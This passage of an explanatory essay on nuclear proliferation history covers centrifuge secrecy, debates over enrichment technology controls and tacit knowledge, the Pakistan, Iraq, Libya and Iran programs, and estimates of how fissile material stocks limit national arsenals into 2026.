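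The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which ran the American nuclear program, brought Zippe to Washington in early 1957 to describe the Soviet centrifuge work he had done as a prisoner of war. From 1958 to 1960 he rebuilt the centrifuge in a small laboratory at the University of Virginia, where Beams worked. The project was unclassified and the AEC helped to publish Zippe's reports, so anyone could read them.

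### What American officials foresaw

The US government had opposed the spread of centrifuges even before it thought they worked well. In 1954 Brazil tried to buy three from a company in occupied West Germany. The machines would have taken many years to make enough HEU for a bomb, but the State Department considered the sale "contrary to U.S. interests" and had the occupation authorities stop it. Burr (2015), in *The Gas Centrifuge Secret*, found no record of the department's exact reasons.

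Zippe's results made the danger more concrete. In February 1960, engineers at Union Carbide, which ran Oak Ridge for the AEC, concluded that a small secret centrifuge plant "would not be too difficult" to build. It would need about 4 megawatts of electricity, compared with hundreds or even thousands for a diffusion plant. In April, AEC staff wrote that the centrifuge was a slightly more attractive route to a bomb than a plutonium reactor, which needed more labor and uranium and was harder to hide.

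Union Carbide's engineers also estimated how long different kinds of countries would need and revised the estimates in 1964. The National Security Archive (2012) published both sets.

| Type of country | Examples | 1960 estimate | 1964 estimate | 1964, knowing something of US work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly industrial | West Germany, Sweden | 5 years | 8 years | 5 years |
| Some industry | Israel, Brazil | 6½ years | 9 years | 7 years |
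| Little industry | Egypt | 8 years, with foreign help | could not do it alone | 9 years, with advisers and imported equipment |

Between the two studies, Union Carbide built centrifuges itself. According to Kemp, a team of no more than 15 people took 15 months to learn to make every component and run a linked group of machines at 80% efficiency. Yet the engineers then lengthened most of their time estimates for other countries. Their team had Zippe's design and the support of American industry, and it built only a test installation. The engineers probably knew how much work remained to build a plant that could supply a bomb.

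In 1960 John McCone, the AEC's chairman, and Secretary of State Christian Herter set out to keep later centrifuge developments secret. McCone doubted this was possible, since a country like Switzerland could develop centrifuges without American help, but thought it "worth trying". West German officials worried that secrecy would make their civilian research look like a weapons program. British experts warned that enough was already public for someone to build inefficient machines that could still make HEU. During 1960 and 1961 the United States, Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands nevertheless agreed to classify the work.

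The agreement kept the number of people with access small. In late 1966 only 495 Americans had clearance for centrifuge information, compared with 20,000 for gaseous diffusion. The three European countries agreed to develop centrifuges together in the Treaty of Almelo, signed in March 1970, and their companies founded the enrichment firm Urenco the next year. About 15 years after the secrecy agreement, A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who had worked in the Dutch part of the program, took centrifuge designs home. McCone had been right to doubt that the secret would last, though secrecy may have delayed countries that had no spy.

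### Kemp's case against technology controls

Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, argues that nearly every country could now build the basic centrifuge of the 1960s without foreign help or materials that exporters could control. He bases this on the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries and on once-secret American and British studies. Because centrifuge plants are also hard to detect, he concludes that governments cannot rely on controlling technology and should concentrate on why countries want nuclear weapons.

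Thirteen of the twenty countries built their enrichment facilities without outside help, and several of the others could have done so, according to Peter Jenkins's review of Kemp's article. Simple designs developed at home took two years on average. Australia's program began with two engineers and had no more than six researchers during its first three years. Kemp interviewed the technical directors of programs in nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran.

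Kemp dates the change to the 1970s and 1980s, when ordinary machine tools became good enough to make centrifuges. He notes in MIT News' *3 Questions* that the necessary tools were still state of the art in the 1950s, when the United States designed its controls. Most countries that developed centrifuges on their own, including Italy and Sweden, never went on to make nuclear weapons. Kemp attributes this to their good relations with the United States and other countries and to the stigma attached to the weapons.

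The two-year figure covers only the development of a working centrifuge. It leaves out the time needed to make thousands of identical machines and run them together for months to produce 25 kilograms of HEU. The averages that Sagan reproduced, which count up to significant output, gave fourteen years, but they include programs that moved slowly because no one was in a hurry, so both figures could be right.

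The cost estimates differ in the same way. James Acton, a physicist who works on nuclear policy, estimates in *On the Regulation of Dual-Use Nuclear Technology* that developing enrichment on a meaningful scale probably costs at least a few hundred million dollars, more than ten times Kemp's $20 million. Kemp's figure is for a small, basic plant, while Acton's includes developing the technology. Brazil's program, which started with perhaps 10 to 20 people and later employed 100 to 150, had cost about $250 million by 2005. That is closer to Acton's figure, though Brazil also wanted reactor fuel and kept improving its machines.

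### Practical skill and failed programs

Kemp accepts that running a research program well is still hard. He thinks Libya, and possibly Iraq, failed more for political and bureaucratic reasons than technical ones, which is close to Hymans's explanation for the high rate of failure since 1970. But Hymans draws a different lesson and criticizes "proliferation determinism", the belief that bombs are now easy to get and that more countries will inevitably have them. If most governments that want a bomb manage their scientists badly, easier technology will help them less than it would have helped the governments of Sweden or Japan, which did not build one.

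Others stress tacit knowledge, the skill that people acquire by doing a job and cannot fully write down. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* contrasts it with explicit knowledge, such as blueprints, which a spy can copy. The historian Michael Dennis, in the CIA's *Tacit Knowledge as Factor*, judges that a lack of tacit knowledge probably won't stop a secret weapons program, but will make early failures more common, raise costs and add years, which gives other governments time to respond.

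How much tacit knowledge matters also depends on the job. In separate trials at Y-12, newly hired operators, nearly all of them women, produced more with the calutrons than physicists did. A company could therefore teach people to run a mature machine fairly quickly, but someone still had to make the machine work first. A country developing its own centrifuge has to learn to do both, and Kemp himself expects controls to slow it down by making it find and fix its own mistakes.

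The political scientist Alexander Montgomery goes further in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, arguing that new technologies have had little net effect on the spread of nuclear weapons. He divides the spread of a technology into four stages: users get access to it, put it to work, fit it into the rest of their program, and face the reaction of other governments. Something can go wrong at each stage. A design may depend on materials or engineers that the buyer lacks, and a program organized around one enrichment method may struggle to switch to another.

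Montgomery's main example is Khan's network, which he chose because technology should have spread most easily there. Khan's stolen plans were incomplete, and Urenco had already abandoned the design. Pakistan dropped its own simpler machine to use it, and Kemp estimates that the resulting design took six years, three times the average for simple centrifuges developed domestically. Iran and Libya bought the same troublesome design. Because all the customers needed similar parts, American and British intelligence agencies could trace their orders. On balance, Montgomery calls the spread of centrifuges a success for nonproliferation.

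That verdict seems too generous. Pakistan did make HEU with its centrifuges, and Montgomery acknowledges that centrifuges have probably enlarged North Korea's arsenal, although its first test used plutonium. The comparison of six years with two also supports Kemp's argument that countries do better without foreign designs. A future government might conclude that it should ignore the black market and build the simple machine.

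Montgomery and Kemp disagree most about why so few countries have nuclear weapons. Montgomery sees a system that corrects itself, in which each new route to a bomb leads to tighter controls, as Iraq's secret program and Khan's network did. Kemp thinks many countries could build a bomb but have chosen not to. In his view, the technology has had little effect so far because few governments have wanted to use it, and that could change quickly if their security got worse. The historical record fits both explanations, because it doesn't show how easily the countries that never tried would have succeeded.

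### Laser enrichment in 2026

Laser enrichment uses light tuned to affect only one of two isotopes, which makes them easier to separate. It might use less energy and space than centrifuges. American researchers spent 27 years and more than $2 billion on it before the company in charge gave up in 1999. In 2006, General Electric bought the rights to SILEX, an Australian laser process.

On 30 November 2026 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licensed Global Laser Enrichment, which owns the rights to use SILEX for uranium, to build a plant at Paducah, Kentucky. According to World Nuclear News' *NRC issues licence for world's first commercial laser enrichment plant* (2026), the plant may provide up to 6 million SWU a year and enrich uranium to at most 8%. It would mostly extract the uranium-235 left in waste from an old diffusion plant.

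The license does not mean that the technology is ready, and the company has not made a final decision to invest. Mercer (2026), in *NRC Licenses First New Laser Uranium Enrichment Plant in Nearly 15 Years*, gives a cost of $1.76 billion and a target of 2030 for commercial production. The NRC licensed an earlier laser plant, in North Carolina, in 2012. No one built it, and according to the NRC, the company gave up that license in January 2021.

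Acton questions whether anyone has properly assessed how the technology would affect the spread of nuclear weapons. A plant that is smaller and uses less power than a centrifuge plant could be even harder to find, and a commercial success might encourage other countries to develop their own. He writes that during the review of the 2012 license, the NRC considered such an assessment the job of other parts of the government, which did not do it. The only known assessment by anyone familiar with the process was the company's own, which reportedly ran to seven pages, including three of author biographies.

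So far, laser enrichment supports Montgomery more than it supports those who expect each new method to make bombs easier to build. Rich countries with skilled engineers have worked on it for more than fifty years without yet using it to produce reactor fuel commercially. But the centrifuge also looked like a failure in 1944, before a small group fixed its faults.

### Does a smaller plant mean an earlier bomb?

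A small plant is quicker to build, but construction is only part of the work. K-25 began producing after 21 months, whereas Union Carbide's engineers allowed at least five years for a small centrifuge plant, even in West Germany. Most of that time would be spent developing the machine, making many copies of it and getting them to run together. Early centrifuges each provided one SWU a year or less, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Tracking the technology*, so a country would need about 5,000 of them to enrich uranium for one bomb a year.

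Small plants also accumulate material slowly. A plant sized for one bomb a year needs the whole year to make enough HEU for its first bomb from natural uranium, whereas Lanzhou at its design capacity could have done it in 18 days. A government that wants its first bomb quickly has a reason to build more than the minimum, which costs more and makes the plant easier to find. It can also feed a small plant with reactor fuel, since most of the enrichment work is already done, but it must have the fuel and get it past inspectors.

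The centrifuge shortens the time between other governments noticing a weapons program and a bomb being ready. A secret plant might give them no warning. A declared plant can switch from reactor fuel to weapon-grade uranium in days, because each centrifuge holds only a few grams of gas and the cascades are short. Wood and colleagues estimate that a plant built to fuel one large reactor could make HEU for dozens of bombs a year, as Holdren's figures also imply.

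Neither effect removes the years needed to learn to make centrifuges. But a country can do that learning openly, in a civilian program, before its leaders decide whether they want a bomb. If they decide to build one, the enrichment could be finished within weeks, and the weapon work would become the pacing item unless it had started early.

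## Pakistan, Iraq, Libya and Iran: design without material, and material without a bomb

The programs in Pakistan, Iraq, Libya and Iran come closer than most earlier ones to having only the design or only the material. Pakistan reportedly had a tested bomb design before its centrifuges had made enough HEU for a bomb. Libya had weapon documents but had not enriched any uranium. Iraq had finished neither its plants nor its weapon when the 1991 Gulf War began. Iran has made enough HEU for about ten bombs but has no known weapon.

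| Country | Weapon work | Fissile material | Further behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | Chinese design reportedly received in 1982; non-nuclear test in 1983 | Own HEU for one bomb about 1986 | Material |
| Iraq | Device possible by mid or late 1991 | First 15 kilograms of HEU no earlier than 1992–93 | Material |
| Libya | Documents received in 2001–02, no work on them | Had not enriched any uranium by 2003 | Neither half close |
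| Iran | Organized program until 2003, no known weapon since | HEU for one bomb by 2022, for about ten by June 2025 | Weapon |

### The argument from practical skill

The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argue in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995) that building a bomb depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that documents do not carry. They therefore reject the view, which the table adopts, that a country either has a design or lacks one. They conclude that if everyone stopped designing weapons for long enough, perhaps two generations, the skill could die out, and anyone who built a bomb after that would have to reinvent much of it.

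The article, reprinted in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996), begins with Los Alamos. The first plan for the laboratory, in the fall of 1942, provided for 43 people, including secretaries. The physicist Eugene Wigner told Edward Teller not to bother joining, because the bomb would be easy once there was enough plutonium. Less than three years later the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000, and most of the unexpected work was engineering.

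MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired weapons laboratory staff. The designers said that even the best computer models only approximate a real explosion, so they rely on judgment learned by working beside experienced colleagues. Many of them opposed a ban on nuclear testing and so had a reason to stress experience, but the minority who favored a ban did not deny that experience was important.

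Their most interesting case is Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, founded in 1952. Its staff had access to everything Los Alamos had written and to the national stock of fissile material, so material did not hold them up. Their first two tests, in the spring of 1953, failed. One left its test tower standing, and Livermore had no successful test until March 1955. But the designers deliberately avoided copying Los Alamos, so the failures are better evidence that new designs are risky than that established ones are difficult. The first tests by other countries all seem to have worked, which counts against the argument.

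MacKenzie and Spinardi admit a larger problem, which is that every national program made its material while it worked on the weapon, so no one knows how long the weapon would have taken alone. Material also cost so much more than the weapon that no government had a reason to economize on weapon work. Los Alamos, for example, used more than 20,000 explosive castings for trials in 18 months. Some of the time programs spent on the weapon may therefore reflect caution. In the 1970s Theodore Taylor, a former Los Alamos designer, argued that a group that obtained material could make a crude weapon with ordinary equipment. No group is known to have made one.

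### Pakistan

According to American officials whom MacKenzie and Spinardi cite, China gave Pakistan the detailed design of a uranium warhead that it had reportedly tested in 1966. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, relies on news reports that China made the transfer in 1982 and included enough HEU for two bombs. He thinks the transfer had little effect on how fast Pakistan built its own bomb, because Pakistani engineers still had to learn the skills needed to make the Chinese device. One American official remarked that a "cookbook design doesn't mean that you can make a cake on the first try," and officials said the engineers needed several years.

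Pakistani accounts date the first successful non-nuclear test of the device, without its HEU, to March 1983. American estimates usually date Pakistan's first bomb quantity of its own HEU to about 1986. If both dates are right, Pakistan had a device it had reason to trust about three years before it had the uranium, much as the Soviet Union had a design from its spies while it waited for plutonium. Pakistani engineers had to acquire practical skill, but they did so while the centrifuges were running, so it took money and effort without delaying the bomb.

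The reported Chinese uranium complicates this. If Pakistan had enough for two bombs in 1982, it did not need to wait for its centrifuges, and the date of its first bomb depended on how long it took to develop the weapon. The successful trial would then have come about a year after the material arrived, the same time that Wohlstetter's team allowed for a country that already had material.

A trial in 1983 is hard to reconcile with the American officials' "several years." They may have meant the time needed to build a dependable missile warhead, or the trial may have used a Pakistani design. Pakistan did not explode a device until May 1998, a few weeks after new Indian tests, so the date of its first test gives almost no indication of when it could first have built a weapon.

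### Iraq

Iraq bought a research reactor from France in 1976, and Israel bombed it in June 1981, shortly before it was due to start. Iraqi scientists had estimated that it could make at most 2 kilograms of plutonium a year, while Israeli estimates were about four times as high. *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons* (Albright 1997) draws on documents, interviews and Albright's own time with the inspectors. Jaffar Dhia Jaffar, who led the program in the 1980s, told inspectors that the program could not have gone ahead with enrichment if Israel had not bombed the reactor.

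Iraqi scientists chose calutrons in 1981 because American publications described them well, export controls did not cover the main equipment, and large stationary machines suited inexperienced engineers. They judged centrifuges too difficult. Iraq did not sign a contract for its first calutron plant, at Tarmiya, until 1987. When Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the plant was at least a year behind schedule.

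Tarmiya was supposed to make 15 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium a year from natural uranium. Albright reports that inspectors expected the first 15 kilograms in 1993 or later with that feed, or in 1992 at the earliest if Iraq could use low-enriched uranium, which it had tried and failed to buy secretly. Fifteen kilograms is little more than half of the IAEA's significant quantity, so by that benchmark a first bomb would have taken nearly another year.

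Iraq formally decided to build a weapon in 1988 and planned to have one by the summer of 1991. The inspectors concluded that it could have finished a device by the middle or end of that year if it had solved certain technical problems. The weapon work was therefore months late, and the calutrons were one to two years behind it. A warhead small enough for Iraq's missiles would have taken much longer than the device.

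In mid-August 1990 Iraqi leaders ordered scientists to build a bomb within six months without waiting for the country's plants to produce HEU. The scientists were to take HEU from reactor fuel under IAEA inspection and enrich part of it further. The plan was several months behind when allied bombing stopped the work in mid-January 1991, and Iraq was unlikely to finish before the summer or the end of the year. Diverting the fuel removed most of the wait for material, so work on the weapon itself became about as likely as the uranium to delay the bomb. Britain's official Iraq Inquiry quotes the IAEA's later finding that inspectors accounted for all of the fuel and removed it from Iraq.

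Apart from that fuel, Iraq had made at most a few grams of weapon-usable material, according to *IAEA and Iraqi Nuclear Weapons*, the Federation of American Scientists' digest of inspection reports. Iraq had spent more than $1 billion on at least five enrichment methods. In 1998 the Washington Institute judged that, without the invasion of Kuwait, the long-range program would probably have produced a small arsenal by the mid-1990s.

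MacKenzie and Spinardi treat Iraq as the test of whether money can replace skill. Iraq had bought modern machine tools, instruments and computer programs from Western companies and had searched the published literature thoroughly, but by 1991 it had still not tested a complete set of non-nuclear parts. Its weapon designers kept improving their plans, but one inspector said he wouldn't want to be nearby if the bomb fell off a desk. A shortage of skilled people slowed both the weapon and the enrichment plants.

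Centrifuges give the best evidence for MacKenzie and Spinardi's view, even though they were writing about weapons. An Iraqi group started work on centrifuges in 1987 and made little progress until German engineers who knew the technology began to help. Wood and colleagues report that the group then advanced steadily and tested a modified version of an old Urenco machine just before the war. Iraq turned down an offer from Khan because it feared a trap. Even with the German help, Iraq was still a few years from a plant of 1,000 centrifuges.

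The inspectors destroyed Iraq's plants after the war but could not remove what its scientists knew. In 1993 the CIA estimated that Iraq would need five to seven years to make material for a bomb once sanctions and inspections ended. Albright thought that if Iraq bought the material abroad, it could have a bomb in less than a year, so most of the expected delay after 1991 came from making the material.

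### Libya

Libya had a small Soviet research reactor and plenty of uranium, having imported 2,263 tonnes of ore concentrate from Niger between 1978 and 1981, but it had no way to enrich the uranium. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008), which reconstructs the program from Libyan statements, samples and shipping records, describes two decades of failed attempts at enrichment. A foreign expert worked on centrifuges in Libya from the early 1980s until 1992 without producing one that ran.

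In January 1984 Khan offered to sell Libyan officials centrifuge technology, but they refused because they thought their country lacked the industry to use it. They bought information from him around 1990, decided it was not worth the price, and went back to him in 1995. In 1997 they received 20 assembled centrifuges and parts for 200 more, and by October 2000 a single machine had passed its first test. Libya then ordered 10,000 centrifuges of a newer type. Parts began to arrive in bulk in December 2002 but never included the rotors, the parts that spin.

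Libya had also imported about 2 tonnes of uranium gas. At the rates given earlier, that is enough to make about 6 kilograms of HEU, a quarter of the IAEA's benchmark for one bomb. On 19 December 2003 Libya announced that it was giving up the program.

Khan's network had sent Libya weapon documents in late 2001 or early 2002. Libya said that it never worked on them. The IAEA found no sign that it had, and concluded that Libya could not have designed or made the components. Because Libya never tried to turn the design into a weapon, its case cannot show how long that takes. It does show how little documents and parts achieve without trained engineers, but the first skill Libya lacked was running centrifuges. Dennis points out that even if Khan had delivered complete factories, Libya would have depended on him for the people to run them.

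The IAEA also found that much of the network's weapon information was in electronic form, which made it easy to copy, and called this a matter of serious concern. If MacKenzie and Spinardi are right, such files help a country with experienced engineers far more than they would have helped Libya.

### Iran

Iran received its first centrifuge drawings and parts from Khan's network in 1987 and ran its first complete group of 164 linked machines in April 2006. The IAEA and Western governments say it had an organized nuclear weapons program until 2003, which Iran denies. Iran reportedly worked on the weapon before it had any HEU of its own, and the organized work had stopped by the time it had enough for a bomb. In 2013 Dennis cited reports that a former Soviet weapons scientist had taught Iranian specialists some of the skills needed for the non-nuclear parts, and interpreted this as an attempt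 to buy tacit knowledge.

The IAEA last estimated Iran's stock at 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60%, as of 13 June 2025, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). At 60%, this contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said in 2025 that it could be enough for up to ten bombs.

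On 13 June 2025 Israel began a 12-day bombing campaign, which the United States joined. It destroyed or badly damaged Iran's known enrichment plants, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran had declared another plant, at Isfahan, the day before the bombing started. Inspectors had planned to visit it on 13 June but have still not seen it. The IAEA told its members on 13 November 2026 that it did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material. Diplomats have said they believe it is in a tunnel network that the bombing targeted. Even a small working plant would matter, because uranium at 60% needs little further enrichment.

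The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. Strikes in that war also hit nuclear facilities, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. Since June 2025 the IAEA has inspected only the Bushehr power reactor, and it cannot say how much enriched uranium Iran has or where it is, although its guidelines call for monthly checks of such material. Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reports that Iran refuses to discuss inspections while the American president threatens further attacks.

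Grossi's figure of ten bombs is a count of material, and the Associated Press account of the November report gives no estimate of how long a weapon would take. Al-Monitor reported in 2022 that a crude weapon would take several months, but that estimate predates the bombing, and the true time could now be longer. Israel said that it had killed at least 14 Iranian nuclear scientists in June 2025, and if MacKenzie and Spinardi are right, the scientists' experience is harder to replace than any document. Some of the skill had probably faded already, since the organized program ended more than 20 years ago. But Dennis expects missing skill to slow a determined country without stopping it, and other governments cannot see whether Iran has trained new people.

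More than four years have passed since Iran first had enough material for a bomb, and no weapon has appeared. That delay would count against the claim that material sets the pace, but Iran's leaders had probably put weapons work on hold. The work halted in 2003 with no confirmed restart, which fits a political decision better than a team trying and failing to build a weapon.

The bombing may also have changed whether the fissile material or the weapon is further behind. If Iran can reach its stock and has a working enrichment plant, building the weapon would take longer than finishing the enrichment. If the uranium is buried or lost and the centrifuges are gone, Iran would have to build new enrichment plants, and material would again be the pacing item.

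## How fissile material limits the size of an arsenal

Every bomb requires fissile material, so a country's production plants limit how fast its arsenal can grow, and its total stock limits how large the arsenal can become. The Union of Concerned Scientists calls the lack of fissile material the main constraint on building nuclear weapons. That fairly described the United States in 1946 and probably still describes India. The United States and Russia, however, now have far more fissile material than their warheads need.

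### From kilograms to warheads

The number of warheads a country can add each year is roughly its annual production of fissile material divided by the amount in each warhead. The largest arsenal it could have is roughly its total stock, minus manufacturing losses and reserves, divided by the same amount.

The amount of fissile material in one warhead has fallen since 1945. Feiveson, Glaser and colleagues put the Hiroshima bomb at about 60 kilograms of HEU and the Nagasaki bomb at about 6 kilograms of plutonium. They estimate that a modern thermonuclear warhead, which is far more powerful, contains on average about 3 kilograms of plutonium and 15 to 25 kilograms of HEU. A country building such warheads needs both materials, so whichever runs out first limits how many it can build.

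China is a useful example because its arsenal is growing from a small stock. Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) yearbook, that China had about 620 warheads in January 2026. An appendix to the chapter puts its weapons plutonium at 2.9 tonnes at the start of 2025, give or take 0.6. If 10% of this is scrap, unfinished parts or reserve (an assumption, since China publishes no figure), the remaining 2,610 kilograms would be enough for 870 warheads at 3 kilograms each, 250 more than China's estimated arsenal.

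| Plutonium stock | Left after 10% deduction | Warheads at 3 kg each | Warheads at 4 kg each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 tonnes (low) | 2,070 kg | 690 | 520 |
| 2.9 tonnes (central) | 2,610 kg | 870 | 650 |
| 3.5 tonnes (high) | 3,150 kg | 1,050 | 790 |

Assuming one more kilogram per warhead cuts the number of warheads the stock could supply by a quarter, slightly more than the difference between the central and low estimates of the stock. China's warhead designs are secret, so outsiders cannot determine how much material each warhead uses.

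HEU may be the tighter limit. The appendix estimates China's stock of HEU for weapons at 14 tonnes, give or take 3. After the same deduction, the central estimate is enough for 630 warheads at 20 kilograms each, almost exactly the number China already has. The warhead counts are not fully independent of the material estimates, because Kristensen and Korda base their counts partly on how much material each country has made.

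### The American shortage

In July 1945 Groves expected seven new bombs in December alone, but by the middle of 1946 the United States had only nine in all. In 1993 Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary released the official totals for 1946 to 1961, according to FAS's *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013*. The stockpile grew from 9 bombs in 1946 to 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948, 170 in 1949 and 299 in 1950. Military planners thought they needed about 400 to defeat the Soviet Union, according to American Diplomacy's *The Sandia Pioneers* (2002).

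Problems at Hanford caused much of the shortage. *Atomic Shield* (Hewlett and Duncan 1972), the official history of the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), explains that steady running in 1945 had made the reactors' graphite expand. This distorted the tubes that held the fuel and carried the cooling water, and all three reactors seemed likely to become unusable within a few years. In early 1946 the Army shut down the oldest one as insurance and ran the other two at reduced power to make them last. By March 1947 plutonium output was a fraction of the wartime rate. The reprocessing plants were also sending used uranium to waste tanks while ore was scarce.

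Parts and trained people were also scarce. On 3 April 1947 AEC chairman David Lilienthal gave President Truman a report that left the number of bombs blank, and told him the figure aloud. It was probably seven, counting only bombs with a complete set of parts, and none was assembled. The civilian teams that had assembled the wartime bombs had broken up, and the military had not finished training its own. One small component came from temporary workshops in Ohio and needed polonium from the same ailing reactors. Acceptable explosive castings arrived only that month.

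The shortage of bombs was partly due to a lack of good designs. The gaseous diffusion plants at Oak Ridge were working very well, but the only proven uranium bomb was the Hiroshima type, which used its uranium inefficiently. In March 1947 the AEC's scientific advisers, led by Oppenheimer, pointed out that the country urgently needed a better way to use its HEU.

### Sandstone

Wartime designers had set aside more efficient bomb designs because simpler ones were more likely to work. Difficulty producing fissile material was one reason to return to them, according to *Operation SANDSTONE*, a Los Alamos history page. In April and May 1948, the laboratory tested three new designs at Enewetak Atoll in the Pacific. They released energy equal to 37,000, 49,000 and 18,000 tons of TNT, compared with about 20,000 for the Nagasaki bomb.

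Norris Bradbury, Oppenheimer's successor as director of Los Alamos, stopped production of the old cores before the third test so that all new material would go into the new models. By January 1949 the AEC expected to make more bombs than the Joint Chiefs of Staff had asked for in late 1947.

Most of the rise from 13 bombs to 50 probably came from a better supply of parts rather than from the designs, since the count of 50 dates from about the middle of 1948, only weeks after the last test. The AEC also restarted the idle Hanford reactor that summer and was building two more. Security rules kept Hewlett and Duncan from publishing production numbers, so it is hard to say exactly how much each factor contributed.

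By a rough calculation, the 299 bombs of 1950 must have used much less plutonium on average than the Nagasaki bomb, through better design and by replacing some of the plutonium with HEU from Oak Ridge. At 6 kilograms each, they would have needed about 1,800 kilograms of plutonium. The three wartime reactors would have made about 1,600 if all had run without a break from early 1945 to mid-1950, at 100 kilograms a year each. A fourth, due for completion in the summer of 1949, could have added at most 100 by mid-1950. Actual output was lower, because one reactor stood idle for about two years and the other two spent part of the time at reduced power.

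In July 1949, Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy, complained that military requirements had "merely reflected" what the AEC's plants could make. In May, the armed forces had already requested more than those plants could supply. The AEC estimated that meeting the request would cost at least $230 million, mostly for another diffusion plant.

The Sandstone tests gave the United States a large but one-time gain, because halving the plutonium in each warhead can only double an arsenal. New plants accounted for most of the later growth. According to FAS, the arsenal peaked at 31,255 warheads in 1967, more than 3,000 times the number in 1946.

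### The first Soviet and British bombs

At first, the Soviet Union could build far fewer bombs. Its first production reactor made enough plutonium in 1948 for two Nagasaki-type bombs, and even a full year at the reactor's best rate would have supplied only about eight. The Soviet Union had copied the American design of 1945, so its bombs needed just as much plutonium, while the United States was moving to designs that used less.

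In the year to March 1953, Britain's Windscale site delivered enough plutonium for three bombs of the Nagasaki type, and the country's first test used one bomb's worth. The next year's deliveries, which probably included some recycled scrap, would have been enough for about 15, the yearly number planners had wanted in 1945.

### Who is near the limit in 2026

The International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM), which prepares the stock figures that SIPRI publishes, estimates that the world had about 1,240 tonnes of HEU and 570 tonnes of separated plutonium at the beginning of 2025, excluding material in used fuel (*The 2025 update on fissile material stocks*, 2026). About 1,100 tonnes of the HEU but only 140 tonnes of the plutonium was in weapons or available for them. Most of the rest of the plutonium is civilian.

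The table shows each country's weapons material per warhead, counting retired warheads awaiting dismantlement. The warhead counts and material stocks come from Kristensen and Korda's chapter and its appendix.

| Country | Warheads | Plutonium (tonnes) | Plutonium per warhead | HEU (tonnes) | HEU per warhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 5,420 | 88 | 16 kg | 672 | 124 kg |
| United States | 5,042 | 38.4 | 8 kg | 361 | 72 kg |
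| China | 620 | 2.9 | 4.7 kg | 14 | 23 kg |
| France | 370 | 6 | 16 kg | 25 | 68 kg |
| Britain | 225 | 3.2 | 14 kg | 22 | 98 kg |
| India | 190 | 0.73 | 3.8 kg | none for weapons | |
| Pakistan | 170 | 0.62 | 3.6 kg | 5.5 | 32 kg |
| Israel | 90 | 0.87 | 10 kg | 0.3 | 3 kg |
| North Korea | about 60 | 0.04 | 0.7 kg | 0.33–1.86 | 6–31 kg |

A country with modern thermonuclear warheads has little material to spare if it holds about 3 kilograms of plutonium and 15 to 25 kilograms of HEU per warhead. China is close to these amounts, and India is close for plutonium. The French HEU figure is doubtful because a 2014 analysis suggested that France might have only 6 to 10 tonnes, though that would still be at least 16 kilograms per warhead.

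### China: old plutonium or new reactors

China stopped making HEU for weapons in 1987 and plutonium in 1991. Analysts debate whether the old stock can support its present expansion or whether it must resume production, and the answer depends on how fast it builds warheads. Kristensen and Korda estimate that China added about 20 warheads in 2025. At that rate, the 250 extra warheads in the worked example would take 12 years to build. The US Defense Department has forecast more than 1,000 Chinese warheads by 2030. Reaching that total would require adding about 95 a year, which would exhaust the spare plutonium in less than three years unless the true stock is near the top of the estimated range.

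More HEU would be fairly easy to produce. The enrichment plant at Heping, which the appendix lists as serving both civilian and military customers, has a capacity of 230,000 SWU a year. At 202 SWU per kilogram, it could make about 1,140 kilograms of HEU annually if it made nothing else, enough for 45 to 75 warheads.

China would find plutonium harder to produce than highly enriched uranium. It has built two reprocessing plants near Jinta, in Gansu province, and appears to have started building a third. The first two could each process 200 tonnes of used power-reactor fuel a year. The fuel is about 1% plutonium, so one plant at full capacity would separate about 2 tonnes a year, equal to two-thirds of China's stock of weapons plutonium. This plutonium would be of lower quality than weapon designers prefer, but Feiveson and colleagues count 5 kilograms of it as one warhead, which makes 2 tonnes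 enough for 400 warheads. In early 2026 it was still unclear whether either plant had started operating, and reprocessing plants often run far below capacity.

China's two CFR-600 breeder reactors, a type designed to make more plutonium than it burns, could supply better material. Russia supplied the fuel for the first and reportedly for the second. IPFM notes that because China relies on Russian fuel and technology, it may not use the material from these reactors for military purposes. That barrier is legal rather than physical, and India's use of CIRUS shows how a government can get around such a promise. China has not published figures for its civilian plutonium since 2016, when it declared 40.9 kilograms.

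China's old plutonium is probably enough for its arsenal to grow steadily into the 2030s, but not for one of well over 1,000 warheads. New civilian plants would let China build an arsenal that large more quickly, though they don't prove that it plans to.

### North Korea, India and Pakistan

North Korea has made very little plutonium. It reportedly declared 37 kilograms in 2008, and after further production and six tests it had about 40 kilograms at the start of 2025. At 3 kilograms each, that is enough for about 13 warheads. Most of its potential arsenal therefore depends on highly enriched uranium, and estimates of that stock range from 330 to 1,860 kilograms.

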